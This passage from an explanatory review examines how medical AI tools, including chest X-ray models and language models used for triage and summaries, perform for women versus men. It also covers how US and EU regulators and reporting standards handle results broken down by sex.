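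Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. Choosing the model whose internal representations revealed least about patients' sex, age or race worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. They suggest that models use these characteristics as shortcuts, which stop working when the link between group and disease changes.

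*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on this rule. In its tests, the version of a model that revealed least about race had some of the largest performance gaps. The two studies are not directly comparable, because this one measured gaps in AUC at one hospital, while the other measured gaps in error rates at several. It also cannot settle whether the rule holds for sex, because every version revealed sex almost perfectly.

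### Large pretrained models

Instead of training an imaging model from scratch, many developers now start from a *foundation model*, which has already learned general features from a very large set of images, and train a small classifier on top. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an early comparison in which a chest X-ray foundation model did worse than an ordinary network trained on CheXpert, particularly for women on the "no finding" label.

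Newer foundation models are more accurate, but they do not reliably perform equally well across groups. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of building a classifier on Rad-DINO, a widely used chest X-ray model. The best one raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855 and improved performance on all seven other tasks, but it narrowed the gaps between groups for some diseases and widened them for others.

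Changing the images used for pretraining may not help either. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained some models on racially balanced images and left one network with random parameters. False alarms differed between racial groups in every case, so the differences probably arise later, from the patients, the labels or the shared threshold. The researchers recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

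Comparing women with men can hide large differences among women. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines a model trained on both images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, how often the model labeled sick patients as healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

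## Language models, whose training population cannot be counted

Women account for 41% of the images in CheXpert and 6% of the patients whose records trained DeepMind's kidney-injury model. Nobody can give such a figure for a *large language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting the next word across huge collections of text. Patients ask them about symptoms, and hospitals use them to draft notes and sort patient messages, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

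Training text describes most patients only indirectly. A textbook may give a drug's dose without listing the participants in the trial behind it, and thousands of other pages may repeat that dose. A famous trial with few women could therefore influence a model more than a balanced one that nobody quoted. Old advice also stays in the text after doctors have dropped it. Guidelines gave women and men the same QRS threshold for resynchronisation devices until 2023, so much of the writing about these devices still gives a single threshold. Case notes also reflect the habits of the doctors who wrote them, such as attributing a woman's pain to anxiety.

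Even a developer with a complete list of its training documents could not count the women and men in them. Developers also train their models further on examples of good answers, which can weaken or strengthen what the models learned from the documents. Researchers therefore have to look for sex gaps in the models' answers.

### Changing only the patient's sex

The usual method is a swap test. Researchers take a description of a patient, change "Mrs" to "Mr" and "she" to "he", leave every medical fact alone and compare the answers. A model $f$ passes on case $x$ if

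$$f(x, \text{woman}) = f(x, \text{man})$$

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A sound swap test also measures how often the answer changes when the same question is repeated.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied the method to 617 records that social workers in London had written about older people's care needs. Each record had a version about a woman and a version about a man. Four models summarised both versions at six different maximum lengths, and Rickman counted the health terms in the summaries:

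| Model | Physical health terms, women / men | Mental health terms, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| BART (2019) | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 |
| T5 (2019) | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 |

Only the differences for Gemma, a Google model, were statistically significant. Its summaries of men contained 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than its summaries of women. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary of an identical record for a woman referred to "subsequent health complications". The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so the gap came from details that Gemma left out of women's summaries. BART and T5 showed some differences in tone and wording, and Meta's Llama 3 showed none on any measure.

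A 5% difference is small on average, but a care manager who reads only the summary could badly misjudge a particular woman's needs. Rickman did not test whether such summaries change the care people receive.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary, attributes the gap to Gemma's training and calls the choice of model a clinical decision. The contrast with Llama 3 supports this. But the commentary also says that Gemma presents women's physical problems as emotional ones, and Rickman's counts do not support that. Gemma used more mental health terms for men. The word "emotional" appeared more often for women than for men, 33 times against 6, but this was in BART's summaries, not Gemma's.

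### How the patient writes

A patient's sex can also affect the answer indirectly, through writing style. Earlier research had linked hesitant and colourful language with female writers. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone more uncertain or more dramatic, and added typos, extra spaces and other formatting errors. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med then advised on just over 200 cases. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

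Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about managing at home 7.8 percentage points more often than repeating the same question did. Dramatic language changed it 12.9 points more often. Some of these changes wrongly reduced care, judging by clinicians' answers to the same messages. These errors rose by about five points with a gender swap and six with dramatic language.

The models gave women worse advice than men about whether to see a clinician. Most of the nine alterations changed the advice for women more often than for men, and the models more often wrongly told women not to come in. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for women. The gap also appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the sex the model guessed.

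The paper found a shift of about 5% towards advice to stay at home. MIT News reports a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper that range counts changes of advice in either direction. The comparison of women with men is weaker evidence than changing the gender in the same case, because the women and men were different people with different illnesses.

A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared 226,191 answers from five models with 7,356 judgements from ten physicians. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Dramatic language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by ten points. For GPT-4o and two of the other models, tone mattered more than the patient's stated gender.

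The researchers also separately analyzed the cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the change. In these cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy, and two other models lost 13 or more. The physicians barely changed, but the researchers had selected the cases on that basis, so this comparison cannot show that physicians are generally more consistent than the models.

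Most models in the newer set tended to recommend care that patients did not need, often more so after the text changed. The 2025 study's finding that altered messages lead to too little care may therefore not hold for other models.

### Emergency triage in 2026

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran a far larger swap test, collecting 374,275 ratings from five models. They wrote patient descriptions from a Boston hospital's emergency records, added invented first names, and made 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's name and gender. The models rated each patient's urgency on the five-level scale that American hospitals use.

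The share of pairs with different ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, a model from Nvidia. But many of those differences cancel out. If the woman's version gets the less urgent rating $r$ times for every time the man's does, then women's net disadvantage is

$$\text{share of pairs that differ} \times \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 11.7% of pairs differed and $r$ was 1.34, so women had a net disadvantage of 1.7 percentage points. For Nemotron, $r$ was 0.92, so men had a net disadvantage of 1.8 percentage points. Many more pairs differed for Nemotron than for Gemini, but the net disadvantage was about the same size. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most lopsided, with an $r$ of 2.15. Its confidence interval (1.90 to 2.44) implies that about 1,100 pairs differed, with the woman rated less urgent in roughly 8% of all pairs and the man in 4%. The other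 two models were close to even.

Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini's share of differing pairs to 0.5%, about as low as when the researchers repeated the same question. It barely reduced agreement with the hospital's ratings. It also removed DeepSeek's tilt, but $r$ rose to 1.25 when the researchers put age back. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with the hospital's ratings.

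A smaller experiment found much wider gaps. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described one patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and varied only the stated age and sex. Each model answered 30 times per version:

| Sent to the emergency room | Woman, 25 | Man, 25 | Woman, 65 | Man, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23% | 90% | 90% |
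| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The 30 answers are repeats of one question, so they show that the models were consistent about this patient, not that they undertriage young women in general.

Developers have since replaced the models that Rickman and the 2025 study tested, and have released successors to most of those tested in 2026. Results for one model are a poor guide to the next, even within a single year, as with Gemma and Llama 3. There is also no reliable figure for how many models are biased. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found gender bias in 93.7% of 16 studies, some of them about tasks such as writing recommendation letters. Wong cites this as bias in over 90% of models, but the review's percentage is of studies.

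### When the same answer is wrong

The case of the young woman with headaches also shows that the swap test can find a difference between the answers for each sex without identifying which answer to change. The models usually diagnosed her with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure in the skull without a known cause. Women have this condition five to nine times as often as men, mostly during their childbearing years, so a doctor would consider it too. Wong argues that the patient still needs urgent care, because the condition can permanently damage her sight and because a tumour could cause the same symptoms. That is a good argument, but Wong did not ask clinicians to judge the answers and acknowledges that either sex's rate might be closer to correct.

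It can also reward a wrong answer. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a troponin level of 20 ng/L on the Abbott test, above the women's limit of 16 but below the men's limit of 34.

| The model's answer | Swap test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" for both | Pass | Wrong for the woman |
| "Raised" for both | Pass | Wrong for the man |
| "Raised" for the woman, "normal" for the man | Fail | Right for both |

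A model that learned a single cut-off from older articles would pass and still miss the woman's heart injury. A model that recommended 10 mg of zolpidem to everyone would also pass despite its error.

Researchers know about this problem and remove cases in which sex obviously matters. Rickman dropped records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, and Young and Matthews excluded pregnancies. Such filters catch conditions that only one sex has, but miss cases where the same blood test result or dose means something different in men and women. Identical answers are most likely to be right in the cases that remain, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model handles the others.

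*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has relied too heavily on treating groups identically. The resulting benchmark covers subjects such as hiring and cultural appropriation. In medicine, the closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), which tested 28 models on drug safety. Their average accuracy fell from 63.6% on ordinary questions to 45.1% on questions where a changed detail about the patient decided whether a safety rule applied. The models did well when the detail pointed to a familiar warning and badly when it should have narrowed or cancelled one. A model needs the same skill to apply a dose or cut-off to women and not to men, although the details tested were not specifically about sex.

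A model's judgment of whether a patient's gender matters can also change with the gender the model is told to adopt. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B judged the patient's gender relevant in 0% of neurology cases when told to answer as a woman, 33% when told to answer as a man and 50% when given no gender. GPT-4.1's figure was 16.7% in all three conditions.

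### Scoring women and men separately

To find errors that a swap test misses, researchers need to know the right answer for each patient and calculate accuracy separately for women and men. Few studies of language models do this.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on X-rays from CheXpert without telling the models the patients' sex. The test set for each of three conditions had 750 images of women and 750 of men, half of them showing the condition. All three models had a higher AUC in men than in women for an enlarged heart (by 1.3 to 3.0 points) and for fluid in the lungs (by 0.7 to 4.5 points). For fluid around the lungs, the differences were smaller and mixed.

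With this many images, chance could produce a gap of up to four or five points. The models also read the same X-rays, so if slightly more of the women's images were difficult, all three results would shift in the same direction. The clearest differences were in false alarms. Gemini correctly cleared 49% of men without an enlarged heart and 41% of women without one. GPT-5.4 had almost equal sensitivity in both sexes for fluid in the lungs, but only because it missed about 96% of all cases.

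*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on written radiology cases and made 36 comparisons of accuracy between female and male patients. Two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, with one favouring women and the other favouring men.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had physicians set the correct urgency for 60 written cases and then varied the patient's sex, race and circumstances. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, rated 52% of emergency cases as less urgent than they were. The patient's sex had no significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out an important effect. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format,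 not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test, unlike an ordinary conversation, forced the model to pick one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions.

None of these studies used a confirmed diagnosis. Earlier X-ray studies found that CheXpert's software-generated labels are unreliable. Young and Matthews came closer to a real outcome by checking urgency ratings against hospital admissions. DeepSeek's ratings matched admissions about equally well in women and men, even though the model showed the strongest bias against women in the swap test. But doctors decide whom to admit, and if they send home too many sick women, a model that underrates women's urgency will look well calibrated.

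Hospitals already have the records for a better test. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with the urgency ratings that doctors gave 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. Its abstract reports results by clinic and by admission, but not by sex. Researchers could use such patients' final diagnoses to compare how often each model rated women and men with a confirmed heart attack as non-urgent.

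## What regulators ask AI devices to show for women and men

A hospital could measure an AI system's errors in women and men from its own records, but before buying the system, it has to rely on what the seller discloses. In the United States, no general rule requires companies to publish an AI device's results by sex. The European Union has passed a law with duties of this kind but postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

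### Clearance by similarity

The FDA regulates software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, with exceptions for some tools that support doctors' decisions. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, and often does not need a clinical study. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 (97.1%) came through 510(k). Another 22 took the de novo route, for new kinds of device without a predicate, and only two went through premarket approval, the strictest review.

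A new device can match its predicate on average and still be worse for women. Suppose the predicate, an older device, finds 90% of cases in both sexes, while the new one finds 94% in men and 86% in women. If the test set has equal numbers of sick women and men, the new device also finds 90% overall. FDA reviewers can ask for the separate figures, but a finding of equivalence does not depend on them. The new device can then serve as the predicate for a later one.

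Companies often test their devices on images and records that hospitals already hold. Of the 505 devices for which Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study, 193 had a retrospective study, 41 had a prospective study without randomisation and 12 had a randomised trial. The other 259 had no reported study design. Stored data can help in comparing the sexes, because a company can quickly gather data from many women with a disease. But any errors in the old diagnoses carry over into the test, and a retrospective study cannot show what doctors will do with the device's results.

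After clearing a device, the FDA posts a short summary, usually written by the company. The full application stays confidential, so outside researchers have to work mainly from the summaries.

### What the audits counted

Several teams have looked for information on sex, using different methods. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* describes an early count by the news site STAT. A later audit covered 691 devices, and Windecker and colleagues covered 903. The most recent paper is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

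| Devices authorised | Number | What the researchers looked for | Devices that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2020 | 161 | Numbers of women and men in the study | 13 (8%) |
| To July 2023 | 691 | Performance reported separately by sex | 49 (7%) |
| To August 2024 | 903 | Sex-specific data from a clinical study | 145 (16%) |
| To December 2025 | 1,357 | A registered trial with an analysis by sex | 5 (0.4%) |

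Windecker and colleagues report the 145 devices as 28.7% of the 505 that had a clinical study. For another 218 devices, the company stated that it had not run a study, and for 180 the documents did not indicate whether there was one. Even 145 may overstate how many devices had results reported for women. The researchers seem to have recorded whether a summary described the participants by sex, so some of these summaries may give the number of women but not how well the device worked in them.

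The audit of 691 devices is best known for finding no demographic information for 660 of them (95.5%). This figure probably refers to missing data on race and ethnicity, because the audit classifies the other 31 devices by their share of ethnic minority participants. Some of the 660 must have had information on sex, since the audit also found 49 devices with separate results for women and men.

The share of devices with data on sex rose from 7% in one audit to 16% in the next, and the second audit's looser definition probably explains much of the rise. For better reporting on newer devices to explain all of it, 96 of the roughly 212 devices added in the second audit (45%) would need to have had such data.

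Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of the 1,357 devices and found them for 34. Five of those trials reported an analysis by sex. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. These counts are compatible with the 505 clinical studies in the earlier audit, because many of those studies measured how accurately a device read stored images. Such studies do not usually require registration, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not count accuracy as a patient outcome.

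The search could also have missed trials, because it relied on registration numbers that companies had cited in FDA summaries and on an automated search of published papers by device name. The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes may therefore be higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

Some of the percentages come from very few trials. Pregnant women were ineligible for five of the 12 trials of heart devices (42%) and one of the three in radiology (33%).

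### Missing from the summary or from the file?

None of these audits could establish what companies had given the FDA. Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean weak oversight, and Windecker and colleagues note that the FDA may hold more than it publishes. A company might have submitted results by sex but left them out of its summary. GAO could answer this question for drugs in 2001 because it had access to the applications, but nobody appears to have done the same for AI devices.

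The FDA also collects reports of harm after a device goes on sale. The audit of 691 devices found 489 such reports, 458 of them about malfunctions. These reports are unlikely to expose a sex gap. A report can describe one tumour missed in a woman, but learning whether the device misses tumours more often in women requires a count of the women and men with tumours it examined.

For a hospital choosing a device, an unpublished result is nearly as unhelpful as a missing one. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers behind the count of 1,357, suggests that buyers ask for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and ask whether its patients resemble their own and whom it excluded. These questions are useful, but a buyer could get all the answers and still not know how the device performed in women.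 Buyers should also ask for sensitivity and specificity by sex.

### What companies have to do

Most of what US authorities want companies to do about sex differences in AI is advice. The main measures had this status in early December 2026:

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to an earlier device | Binding, but with no general duty to report results by sex |
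| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Representative data and results by subgroup | Draft, and not binding even once final |
| US disclosure rule for health record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Binding until December 28, 2026 |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Providers' use of decision tools | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Representative data, checks for bias, accuracy by group | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
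| Reporting standards for research papers | Results by subgroup, among much else | Voluntary |

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices as recommendations on what to include in a marketing application and how to design and maintain a device. The FDA advises companies to use data that reflect the intended patients and to report performance by subgroup, including sex. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that labelling should explain a device's limitations in plain terms.

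Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalising it as a second-tier priority. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency moved it to the top tier for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, it asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

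According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told a conference that developers are required to train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients, and should validate them in those patients. This is stricter than the draft guidance, which cannot impose such a requirement. Reviewers may insist on it in practice, but the public summaries contain too little about training data to confirm this.

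For certain radiology software, including programs that help doctors find and diagnose cancer, binding FDA regulations require a test set that represents typical patients and has enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. The regulations do not name sex as one of those subgroups, so whether it counts as one depends largely on what the reviewer asks for.

Finalising the guidance could still help. Advice alone seems to have influenced drug companies after 1993, and makers of AI devices also want a smooth review.

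### A disclosure rule that ends in December

Many predictive tools never go through FDA review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that software can fall outside the legal definition of a device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exception, but some tools built into electronic health records do.

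Weak tools of this kind can become widely used. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis detection model made by the medical records company Epic. More than half of US hospitals used the model, yet it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to a nutrition label. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software. The required facts include the tool's intended use, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also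 lists the use of demographic data and a description of the training and test data. A hospital could therefore find out whether a tool used sex as an input and whose data it was trained on.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, is now ending the requirement. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version, released on October 26, removed only 14. The final rule still drops the model cards, and developers will no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

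*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay on the change, gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software.

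The commenters have the better argument, because a purchasing committee has time to study a tool's training data, which a doctor on a night shift does not, and the committee's decision affects every patient. ONC's reliance on the FDA is also doubtful, because the FDA does not review many of these tools and loosened its policy in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will generally not enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. One condition is that doctors can check the basis for the recommendation, which is harder if the developer discloses less.

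The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers, rather than developers, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use sex, race, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital that searched only for tools with sex as an input would miss any that are unfair because they leave sex out, as version 2.0 of the GRACE score did. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such tools.

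Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to do this, but a small rural hospital probably does not, and it also has too few patients to check the tool itself.

### The EU's data duties

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal requirement on training populations. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Their statistical properties must suit the groups of people the system will be used on, and the data must reflect the setting where it will be used. Developers must also look for and counter biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination,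 and identify gaps in the data.

A developer that sold ordinary hospitals a kidney model trained on 94% male records would have difficulty meeting this standard. The Act is unclear about less extreme cases because it does not say how many women the training data must include. Models trained on proportionate data can also perform worse for one sex, as some chest X-ray models did.

The Act also requires the developer's technical file to state how accurate the system is for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. The instructions given to the hospital must include performance for such groups "when appropriate". This second requirement may prove more useful to hospitals than Article 10, because they can use separate error rates directly. But "when appropriate" gives developers room to decide that sex is not relevant.

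None of these duties applies yet. An amendment moved their start to December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Developers that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

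Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the law works. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI medical devices like the FDA's, so researchers cannot easily repeat the American audits there or measure reporting before the duties begin.

### Voluntary standards for research papers

Researchers have also written standards for one another, including TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist for papers on models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, describe anything they did to make the model fair, and say whether they assessed the outcome the same way in every group. This last item could reveal a problem like the one in the Scottish troponin trial, where women had fewer angiograms than men.

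STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease. Its 40 items include bias, fairness and how researchers assembled their data. STANDING Together (2024) covers data sets. It recommends that people who create a data set describe which groups it includes, which are missing and what biases are likely. It also recommends that people who use the data set identify groups at risk of harm and compare how well the AI system performs for them.

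A paper can meet a reporting standard without good results, or even without an analysis by sex if the authors state that they did not do one. Such disclosure is still useful to readers. The larger problem is that authors often ignore these standards. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers on machine-learning prediction models against the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist and found that the typical paper reported only 39% of the applicable items. The newer standards are too recent for a comparable assessment.

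These standards also do not apply to most commercial devices. Only 272 (39%) of the 691 devices in the audit had an associated peer-reviewed paper. Journals can refuse a paper that leaves out results by sex, but they have no influence over a company that does not publish. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that health insurers could tie payment to proven benefit, which would give companies a financial reason to produce the evidence.

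### How many women are enough?

A validation study's total size says little about how precisely it measures a device's performance in women. Only women who have the disease count towards the device's sensitivity in women. To estimate a sensitivity $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

women with the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138. If the true sensitivity is only 80%, the number rises to about 246.

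If the researchers simply test patients as they arrive, the total depends on how common the disease is:

| Share of women tested who have the disease | Women needed | Patients needed, if half are women |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 276 | 552 |
| 10% | 1,380 | 2,760 |
| 1% | 13,800 | 27,600 |
| 0.1% | 138,000 | 276,000 |

If women were only 20% of those tested and 1% had the disease, the study would need 69,000 patients.

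Most studies of AI devices are much smaller. Among the summaries in the 691-device audit that included a sample size, the median was 300 patients. If half of those patients are women and half of the women have the disease, the margin of error for the device's sensitivity in women is about seven points. If only 10% of the women have the disease, the study includes 15 sick women and the margin is about 15 points. The Michigan team's test set of veterans included about 19 women with severe kidney injury, which would give a margin of around 13 points.

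Comparing the sexes takes even more patients. If a device finds 90% of cases in men but 85% in women, a study needs about 680 women and 680 men with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with 138 of each could easily miss it.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards, with subgroup analyses planned in advance. These totals can leave too few women with the disease for a precise estimate. If half the patients are women and 10% of them have the disease, a study of 500 includes only 25 women with the disease, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Even a trial of 2,000 has a margin of about six points. A better rule would set separate minimums for women and men with the disease.

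For a rare condition, a company can reach 138 confirmed cases by collecting them from many hospitals' stored records, then add a sample of healthy women to measure specificity. This is far cheaper than testing 138,000 women. But the stored cases include only women whom doctors diagnosed, so the device may look more accurate than it is if doctors tend to miss less obvious cases. The mix of sick and healthy women is also artificial, so researchers have to adjust for the true disease rate before they can say how often a positive result is right.

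The alternative is to keep counting cases after the device goes on sale. If hospitals use it on 100,000 women a year and 0.1% have the disease, 138 cases will accumulate in about 17 months. Someone would have to collect each woman's final diagnosis, including later diagnoses in women the device had cleared.
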